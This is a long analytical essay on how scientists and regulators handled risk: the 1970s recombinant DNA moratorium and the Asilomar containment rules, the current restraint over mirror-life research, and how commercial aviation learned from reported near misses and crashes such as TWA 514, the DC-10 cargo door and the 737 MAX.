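In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave a short loose strand at each end of a piece. Two pieces with matching ends stick together, whatever organisms they came from. A biologist could therefore insert a toad's gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome. In this process, called cloning, a bacterium that takes in the plasmid passes copies to its descendants as it divides, and a flask soon holds billions of copies of the toad's gene.

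The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). It grew easily, and researchers had studied it for so long that Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* calls it arguably the best-understood species in the world. But it also lives in the human gut, where it exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

Scientists feared that if a researcher put a gene from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a few of the bacteria might get into somebody's mouth, settle in the gut and spread to other people. Even if the laboratory strain soon died out, it might first pass the plasmid carrying the gene to hardier bacteria. More people might then develop cancer. If the plasmid carried a gene for antibiotic resistance instead, a useful drug might stop working.

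The first step was easy to imagine, because many people entering the field were biochemists who thought of viruses and bacteria as chemical reagents and had never learned to handle them safely. Some researchers still sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth.

### From one postponed experiment to a worldwide halt

Paul Berg of Stanford University was the first to hold back. His laboratory had joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the work from Berg's student Janet Mertz and objected that it might endanger laboratory workers if the new DNA got into *E. coli*. Katja Grace's case study describes putting it there as the natural next step, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that Berg had not planned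 to do so. Berg was annoyed at first, but after talking to colleagues he found that he could not be certain his staff were safe. He put the work on hold and organised a meeting on laboratory hazards, which took place in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

That summer the technique became much easier. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put a plasmid carrying a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, and the gene worked. In June Boyer described the new methods at a research conference in New Hampshire. The audience was excited and then worried, and voted to write to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter and made it public. It asked for a group to study the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge of that group.

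The group published its answer in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry, or combining resistance genes in ways not found in nature;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

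They asked colleagues only to think carefully before cloning animal DNA. According to Grace, they kept the list short partly so that others would be more likely to accept it. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile research.

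Cohen and Boyer both signed, although the halt covered the kind of experiment they had just made possible. Time's *Doomsday* identified only one precedent for such self-policing, a 1939 request by a few physicists that their colleagues stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

The promised meeting took place at Asilomar on 24–27 February 1975, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. Between 134 and 150 scientists came, depending on the account, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The arguments were heated, and until the end the organisers doubted that the participants would agree on anything.

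On the last evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a chance to speak, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment harmed somebody. The talk frightened many of the scientists there. The next day they voted overwhelmingly to let most of the work resume under strict rules. Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against the organisers' statement. Watson had decided soon after signing that the concerns were mistaken.

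An NIH committee then turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines, which the agency issued in July 1976.

### How containment replaced the halt

The rules agreed at Asilomar rest on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* divides experiments into four classes. In the table, the host is the organism that receives the new DNA, and the vector is the plasmid or virus that carries it in.

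| Risk | Example | Main physical precautions | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary |
| Low | Cloning frog DNA | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | The safest available |
| Moderate | Cloning monkey DNA | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, lower air pressure inside so that air flows inwards | Weakened, so that they multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
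| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to another useful drug | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Weakened and rigorously tested |

The rules required a researcher cloning random pieces of monkey DNA in *E. coli* to use moderate containment and a weakened host and vector. The DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, seemed more likely than a frog's to contain hidden viruses that could make people ill, and nobody could say in advance which random pieces might carry one. Once the researcher had fully characterised a piece, the rules allowed an ordinary vector under moderate containment, and later, when safer hosts and vectors became available, low containment.

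Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

Weakened bacteria made it much easier to restart the work. Participants realised at the meeting that they could breed strains and vectors that would hardly survive outside a laboratory, and they agreed to share them freely. The NIH guidelines of 1976 graded these biological barriers separately from the physical ones. Physical containment ran from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, for which researchers needed the airlocks and showers they used with the deadliest known pathogens. Biological containment had three levels:

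- EK1: the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human gut.
- EK2: a strain altered so that on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.
- EK3: an EK2 strain whose safety researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals.

A rough calculation shows why the guidelines used both kinds of barrier. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion (10¹²) bacteria. If somebody spilled the whole litre down a drain, about one in 100 million (10⁸) bacteria of an EK2 strain would survive, leaving 10,000 survivors. If physical barriers let out only one bacterium in 10,000, 100 million would escape and about one would survive. The two protections multiply only if they fail independently, and a careless laboratory might both leave a cabinet open and use the wrong strain. Large cultures worried people because ten times as many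 bacteria would leave ten times as many survivors.

The scientists at Asilomar insisted that researchers test weakened strains before relying on them. They were right to, because the strains turned out to be hardier than people had believed.

### Why the episode is impressive

Scientists called for a halt only thirteen months after the New Hampshire conference, before any harm had occurred. Stopping was a real sacrifice, because the new method had just opened up a huge range of questions about how genes work, and anyone who kept going would have had a head start.

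The National Library of Medicine and Grace both report that the halt was universal. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. That is still fairly good evidence that researchers complied, because they do experiments in order to publish them, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation.

Companies later followed the NIH guidelines even though they were not required to. Grace attributes this partly to social pressure and partly to strong incentives, and adds that companies had more money than universities to spend on safety and were stricter about it.

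The rules also changed as the evidence did. The ozone treaty was designed so that its limits could be tightened, and the parties tightened them. The biologists started with strict rules and expected to relax them, writing at Asilomar that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected. Within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and by 2015 the guidelines put few limits on recombinant DNA research. It is easier to ask people to accept a precaution when they have good reason to think it will end if it proves unnecessary.

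Some of Asilomar's benefit did not depend on whether recombinant DNA was dangerous. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church regard better physical safety in laboratories as one of its most important results. Biochemists who had never worked with microbes had to learn how to handle them.

### What made restraint possible

The field was small, and its best-known members led the effort. Three of the five organisers of the Asilomar meeting later won Nobel Prizes, the first that same year. Other researchers in such a small field would have found it awkward to ignore them. Martin Rees, an astronomer who writes about catastrophic risks, suspects that scientists would find it harder to reach a voluntary consensus now because competition and commercial pressure are more intense. AI researchers who sign open letters calling for a pause, and companies that briefly stop their own training, are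 trying to reach such a consensus under that pressure.

A few companies took part in the discussions at Asilomar, but most of the work was still academic. Berg thinks the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research. He advises publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies become involved.

The NIH could enforce the 1976 guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withdraw its support from anyone who broke the rules. This better explains why researchers obeyed the guidelines than why they observed the 1974 halt, which no funder enforced.

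The halt was also short enough for a doctoral student to wait out without changing careers. The 1974 letter came with a promise of an international meeting early the next year, and most of the work could resume after seven months.

Finally, the scientists seemed to have a safe way to go back to work. This is probably the most important condition and the hardest to reproduce. Grace asks whether the same scientists would have stopped the field indefinitely if the experiments had looked too dangerous to do at all. They could have moved many experiments to a stricter containment class, but not those already in the top one. Many wanted to continue their research, and a significant minority believed on principle that nobody should ever constrain science. The scientists did set aside a few experiments that they thought too dangerous for any existing laboratory, but this is weak evidence that they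 would have given up the whole technique.

### Whether it was a false alarm

The danger that prompted the moratorium hardly existed. Biologists later found that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less novel than they had seemed. Researchers already knew that mutant organisms were usually feeble, and the microbiologist Bernard Davis argued at the time that natural selection would work against the new bacteria outside the laboratory. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have recognized that the danger was so small.

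The argument for the decision to stop is convincing. A small chance of a very large harm can justify a pause, even if the pause later proves unnecessary. In 1975 the scientists at Asilomar wrote that they knew nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms, and a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for time to think about that.

The case does much less to show that the precautions would have worked, because there was no real hazard for them to avert. Grace gives the example of dangerous organisms that escape about once a month, and elaborate safety rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms caused a brief stomach ache, the rules would halve the problem, but if the first outbreak destroyed civilisation, they would gain the world about a month.

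The scientists were also judging their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues thought their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, said he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if they had affected his own research. "Self-restraint" is a slightly misleading name for what happened, because Berg stopped in response to an objection from someone in another laboratory. His case suggests that researchers are better at noticing one another's risks than their own.

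### What the scientists left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, think the meeting succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific questions. Scientists later tried a similar process for stem cells, where people disagreed about morality rather than laboratory risk, and it apparently failed.

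Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that the participants considered mainly the experiments they wanted to do themselves. They left out commercial uses and deliberate misuse. One working group did warn about military applications and recommended that countries ban them by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force the month after the meeting, but the Soviet Union, which had joined it, secretly built a huge weapons programme. Containment protects against accidents by people trying to avoid them. Berg and Baltimore were probably right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in four days, but that means a meeting of this kind can deal with only part of the danger.

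The range of participants was also narrow. Critics complained that the organisers had left out relevant experts on public health and the environment. The participants acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote that molecular biologists do not generally study how bacteria infect people or survive in nature, and would need help from those who do. Berg defends the meeting by saying that so many journalists attended that nobody could call it secret, but people who lived near laboratories still had no part in the decision.

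### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research at the P3 containment level. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, at which scientists argued on both sides. The city council then halted P3 and P4 research in the city and created a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

The board spent months questioning experts. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards, and in February the council made the recommendation local law. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that none of the controls proposed by federal, state and local legislators became law in the 1970s, although Congress never passed one.

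Many scientists had feared that outsiders would stop their research if they got control of it. In Cambridge, outsiders did get control. They delayed the most heavily contained work for about as long as the scientists' own halt had lasted, then allowed it. Cambridge is only one city, and its two famous universities make it friendly to science, so the result might have been different elsewhere. Even so, the Cambridge case makes it hard to argue that ordinary people could not have taken part in the original decision.

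### Self-regulation as a way to avoid laws

Participants and critics agree that many scientists at Asilomar wanted to keep control of regulation. This affected how they presented their conclusions. When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers refused to publish its view at length alongside them. Krimsky suspects the organisers feared that visible disagreement would encourage others to take over regulation.

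*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the view that scientists can restrain themselves. Scientists now celebrate the meeting as a model in which they govern themselves, win the public's trust and secure a technology's benefits for society. Hurlbut thinks this model may get the public to acquiesce and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but that in the end it has bred distrust.

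Berg believed the opposite, that scientists earned much trust by raising the problem themselves. Both may be right, because Berg was describing the years just after the meeting and Hurlbut the half-century since. But people have come to distrust scientists for many reasons, and it would be very hard to tell how much of that distrust comes from a meeting in 1975. Hurlbut's argument about democracy is stronger, because a small group decided what risks everybody else would run, and most of its members stood to gain if the research continued.

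The scientists' wish to avoid legislation also weakens the claim that they acted on conscience alone. Fear of lawsuits helped them reach agreement on the last morning, and fear of Congress gave them a reason to keep to the rules afterwards. If so, self-restraint worked partly because of the threat of outside control, and researchers who expect no such threat have less reason to restrain themselves.

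### Mirror-image bacteria

In February 2025, fifty years after the original meeting, scientists met at a conference called the Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that an entreaty signed there asked researchers not to create "mirror life" unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems, the viruses that infect bacteria, and most antibiotics recognise their targets by shape, so they might not work on a mirror bacterium.

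Such a bacterium might struggle to digest ordinary food, most of which would have the wrong handedness for it. But *E. coli* can live on some nutrients that have no handedness, and other bacteria build what they need from simple chemicals such as carbon dioxide. Mirror versions could presumably do the same. If one escaped, it might infect people, livestock and crops, and spread through soil and water with few natural enemies.

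In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report that Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* puts at 299 pages. Like Berg, some of them had worked on what they later warned against. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers describe starting to develop a mirror cell around 2018. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a later workshop on the subject.

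Restraint should require less sacrifice with mirror bacteria than it did in 1974, when biologists temporarily gave up a method they badly wanted. The main practical use suggested for mirror bacteria is to manufacture mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without the bacteria. NTI's *Risky Business* finds no practical benefit in mirror life at all.

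But the 38 scientists asked researchers not to make mirror organisms even with built-in biological containment, the safeguard biologists relied on in 1975 to end the first moratorium. This restraint would have to last indefinitely, while the technique keeps getting easier. The United Nations Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. Laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material. In a passage quoted by the United Nations University, the board rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

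Researchers therefore need to agree where to stop between the two. Many regard the mirror ribosome as the critical step because ribosomes build a cell's proteins. Some scientists want nobody to make one. Others think it would be a useful tool and is still a long way from a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write a later warning and co-founded a company that works with mirror proteins, argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* for a line far enough short of the final danger that crossing it slightly would not be a disaster.

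A few scientists doubt that the danger is so great. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also says that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and should still work. Researchers can test much of this with mirror molecules alone, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such experiments. The wording of the 2025 entreaty leaves room to relax it if Perrin is right.

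Nobody has yet made a mirror organism. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. Glickstein and colleagues at RAND estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

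So far the restraint consists mostly of public statements. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told The Biologist he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warnings. A ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of long stretches of mirror DNA are still proposals.

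Checking compliance would also be a problem. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a method that British researchers proposed in November. They would add fluorescent dyes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists, which should reveal the handedness of the molecules inside. They have not tested the method yet and plan to start with ordinary cells.

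## The view that safety comes from reporting and investigating failures: commercial aviation

Airlines and their regulators have usually acted after people died, whereas biologists stopped their experiments in 1974 before anyone had fallen ill. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, the United States began to overhaul its air traffic control. The overhaul was still under way in 1960, when two more airliners collided over New York, killing 134 people, according to *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation*, a history page from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

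The case for reporting and investigation is that the industry learned from such disasters, and later from near misses. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, writes in its *2025 Safety Report* (2026) that safety improves when "hazards are reported, analyzed, and acted upon" and the lessons spread quickly. Aviation has become very good at reporting and analysing hazards but is less reliable at acting on them.

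### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, high winds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. The controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 nautical miles away and did not give them a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, the altitude shown on the side view of the approach chart. The overhead view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch of the route. The captain noticed that figure but decided it did not apply. A warning horn sounded seven seconds before the aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet.

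In *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that pilots and controllers had different ideas of what "cleared for the approach" meant. The captain expected a controller with radar to keep the aircraft clear of high ground. The controllers thought the crew was navigating for itself. About half an hour earlier, the pilot of another flight had received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude and landed safely.

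The United Airlines crew that had made the same mistake in October reported it to the airline through a programme started that January. The programme let pilots report mistakes anonymously and without punishment. United contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower and asked several of its own pilots to read the chart, which all of the pilots read correctly. United decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and sent its crews a reminder.

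The FAA could have prevented the crash with information it already had. Both the US Air Force and TWA itself had told it that pilots could misunderstand the phrase, and the NTSB found that the agency had known about the confusion for several years. Most accounts of the crash stress, correctly, that pilots at other airlines never heard about United's near miss. Sharing United's report might well have saved Flight 514, since a TWA crew could have read it.

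### How the reporting system works

Witnesses told the investigators that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they were afraid of punishment. In May 1975 the FAA invited them to send it reports, but pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* says the programme ran for about a year "without result".

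The FAA therefore asked NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, to run the system. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its researchers wanted to study human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975 (NASA, *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday*, 1996), and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system, but FAA rules forbid the agency to ask who sent a report, and NASA may not tell the FAA.

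NASA needs the reporter's name at first because its analysts sometimes telephone to ask what happened. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved, return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and destroy the original. By 1996 the system had handled more than 338,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

The returned slip is also the reporter's proof of having filed. Because the FAA never learns who wrote a report, a reporter needs immunity only if the agency finds out about the mistake in some other way, for example from radar. It may still rule that the person broke a regulation, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the case meets the conditions set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

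- the person did not break the rule deliberately;
- there was no crime or accident, and the event did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days.

The conditions let a pilot admit an honest slip at little risk without giving reckless pilots a way to escape punishment.

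When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever could fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a piece of pavement for a taxiway. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

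NASA cannot order anyone to act on its alert bulletins. In the reporting system's first quarter, it sent 130 bulletins and received responses to 108, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of the system's work. That is a high response rate, though a response does not necessarily mean that the problem was fixed.

The reports are also useful when studied together. Researchers drew on them to develop crew resource management, which trains pilots to share information and question each other's decisions. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule that bars crews from nonessential tasks during critical parts of a flight.

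Many airlines now also run their own reporting programmes. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002, points out that an airline can fix its own problems quickly this way but may be tempted to hide embarrassing information. Other airlines also can't learn from the reports unless the company shares them.

Voluntary reports are a poor measure of how safe flying is. People choose what to report, so a rise in reports about runway mix-ups could mean there are more mix-ups or that more people trust the system. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects similar reports from business aviation, writes in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) that they show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. NASA wrote in 1996 that the reporting system had saved lives "without any doubt", but by 2026 it was more cautious and wrote that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented.

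### Investigation, certification and warning devices

Investigators need to be independent because the regulator may be partly to blame. Congress has given the NTSB the job of finding the cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States, as the board's chair explained in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The board does not write or enforce aviation rules, so it has no earlier decisions of its own to defend. In the TWA case, it named the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion as a contributing cause. But it can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to make them.

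Certification is meant to find hazards before an aircraft carries passengers. The manufacturer has to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived that number from experience:

1. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours.
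3. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 systems failures that could each be catastrophic.
4. To keep the total at one per 10 million hours, each failure can happen only once per billion hours.

So even this precaution depends on earlier crashes, which supplied the starting figure. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can test an aircraft for that long. Engineers calculate the risk instead, using assumptions about how parts fail and how quickly pilots react.

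Regulators have also required devices that warn crews of danger. The FAA ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems before the NTSB published its report on Flight 514. AeroSafety World's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* credits them with a large fall in crashes of this kind. The early devices measured the distance to the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In 1997 Honeywell began selling a version that compares the aircraft's GPS position with a map of the terrain. Over the next five years the company counted 20 incidents in which the new system had saved an airliner.

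Airlines also download data from flights on which nobody noticed anything wrong and look for patterns, such as aircraft regularly approaching a particular airport too fast. Since 2007, US airlines have pooled much of this data in a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, so that they can compare results without exposing individual pilots.

In 1997, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The team studied past crashes, estimated how much risk each possible measure would remove, and concentrated on the most effective ones. According to the FAA, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

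The FAA attributes the fall to new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work. Crashes are so rare that the exact percentage depends heavily on the dates chosen; a single crash, of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo in February 2009, killed 50 people. Even so, the team committed to a target in advance and the industry met it, which is better evidence than a success explained afterwards.

### How much safer flying became

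Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated the risk that a passenger who boards a scheduled flight anywhere in the world will die in an accident or an attack.

| Period | One death for every |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

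The risk roughly halved every decade, falling to about a fortieth of its level in the first period. In the 1970s the United States had about one air disaster a year, according to the pilots' association AOPA. US airlines later went almost 16 years without a major disaster, from the Colgan crash to January 2025.

The reporting system cannot have caused most of this decline. Britain set up a similar system only in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997, but the worldwide risk was falling throughout. Some of the largest gains came even earlier. Boeing's figures for jets in the United States show about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, when few jets were flying, and fewer than two within ten years.

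Part of the improvement came from jet engines, which fail much less often than the piston engines they replaced. Jets can also fly above most bad weather. Simulators let pilots practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air, and radar and satellite navigation made it harder to get lost.

These advances came partly from learning from failures. Engineers made engines more reliable by finding out why the old ones had broken, and instructors base simulator exercises on real accidents. It is very hard to say how much of the improvement would have happened without investigators. Reporting and investigation appear to have helped direct a broad technical improvement, and they probably matter more now that the obvious faults are gone.

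### The DC-10 cargo door

In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off near Windsor, Ontario, at nearly 12,000 feet. The sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold broke the cabin floor above, as the NTSB described in *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA*. The captain landed safely in Detroit, so investigators could examine the aircraft and interview the crew.

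Investigators found within weeks that ground staff could close the door so that it looked locked when it was not. On 6 July the NTSB recommended a lock that nobody could close unless its pins were fully engaged, and vents that would protect the floor if a door failed.

The FAA had begun to draft a binding order for DC-10 operators. Its head then spoke to the president of the Douglas division of McDonnell Douglas, which made the aircraft. According to RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019), the two agreed that a far-reaching order was unnecessary. The company would send airlines service bulletins instead. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* names the men as John Shaffer and Jackson McGowen and says the arrangement is usually called a gentlemen's agreement.

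That summer Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, a subcontractor on the DC-10, wrote a memo predicting that airlines would lose aircraft if nobody changed the design. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that Convair's managers did not pass it on, because they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew.

On 3 March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came off near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Three days later the FAA issued its first binding order on the door. In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), the NTSB pointed out that the order relied on three bulletins the manufacturer had published before the board made its recommendations in July 1972. The order still did not fully meet those recommendations. A better lock had been available since October 1973, and the board asked the FAA to require it.

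The Windsor incident was about as clear as a warning could be. It killed no one, revealed the exact fault, and came 21 months before the crash. More reporting would not have helped, because everyone who needed to know about the door already knew.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals, so most pilots did not know it existed. The FAA sent airlines an emergency directive reminding crews how to respond to this kind of problem, and Boeing began to rewrite the software.

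In December the FAA estimated that if MCAS were left as it was, even with the directive, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its life of about 30 years. That is about one crash every two years. The estimate is in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority published in September 2020. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

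A rough calculation helps explain the decision, which looks indefensible next to the figure of 15 crashes. The estimate assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each flies for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Only a few hundred aircraft had entered service by early 2019, and together they would fly about 200 aircraft-years before July. On those assumptions, the chance of a second crash before the fix was about 2%.

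The main weakness was the FAA's assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly if MCAS went wrong. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, both in the same Lion Air aircraft. The first managed to land, and the second crashed the next day. If one crew in four failed instead of one in a hundred, the 2% would become about 40%.

Boeing also had evidence that the FAA lacked. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the same problem in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance was based on a four-second response. Boeing found no record that it had told the agency about the test.

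An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The month before, FAA staff had concluded in a draft review that Boeing broke no rules when it certified MCAS. The committee argued that if that was true, the certification process was at fault. That is hard to dispute, but the committee is less fair when it implies that officials knowingly accepted 15 crashes, since they always expected Boeing to fix the software long before that many happened.

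### Close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The collision killed 67 people, the most in an American commercial aviation accident in more than 20 years, as KEYT reported. A helicopter route passed close to the approach path to one of the airport's runways.

Records of aircraft positions had shown the danger for years. Flying magazine, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The board counted any case in which they were less than a nautical mile apart and within 400 feet vertically, so most were not narrow escapes, but 85 of them, about two a month, were extremely close.

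In its final report, the NTSB blamed the FAA for putting the route there, for not regularly reviewing the available data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The FAA had also received repeated warnings that the risk was growing, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The NTSB listed the lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations as a contributing cause, according to the text reproduced on a blog by Kent (2026), an instructor in crew resource management. Investigators had made much the same complaint after Flight 514, half a century earlier.

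In the Washington case, unlike the other two, no single event stood out. All 15,000 encounters ended safely, and people tend to treat something as normal after seeing it happen safely thousands of times.

These three cases are well known because they ended in disaster. When somebody fixes a hazard in time, there is no crash to investigate, so nobody can say what share of aviation's warnings go unheeded. Acting on the warning in any of the three cases would also have placed an immediate burden on a manufacturer, an airline or the Army to prevent an accident that might never have happened.

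### Why the industry cooperates

Passengers cannot easily tell a safe airline from a dangerous one, so a crash can frighten them away from flying in general. Airlines therefore have a reason to help their competitors avoid accidents, and they share safety data that most companies would keep secret. Pilots have an even stronger reason to report hazards, because they could die in a crash.

Crashes hurt manufacturers too. The MAX crashes led regulators to ground Boeing's best-selling jet and cost the company billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Yet the prospect of such losses did not make Boeing careful enough. The company wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. Its chief technical pilot for the 737 talked foreign airlines out of requiring that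 training and boasted to a colleague about how much money this saved Boeing. In 2016 the company gave the pilot's team an award. After the two crashes, Boeing recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

The savings from skipping the training were certain and immediate, while a crash was unlikely in any given year. Shared losses can persuade companies to pool information about hazards, but a manager facing a deadline may still not spend money to address one.

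### Why learning needs accidents that society can survive

Denny Fitch was a pilot travelling as a passenger on a United DC-10 that lost its flight controls in 1989. He helped the crew steer with the engines, and 184 people survived the crash landing while 112 died. In a speech reported by NASA, Fitch said that "safety often doesn't come until after there is a body count" and that the industry had to solve problems before then.

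Aviation can learn this way because even its worst accidents kill hundreds of people, not millions. After a crash, investigators recover the wreckage, regulators can ground the rest of the fleet, and other people go on flying. Tens of millions of flights a year also produce enough small failures to show which precautions work.

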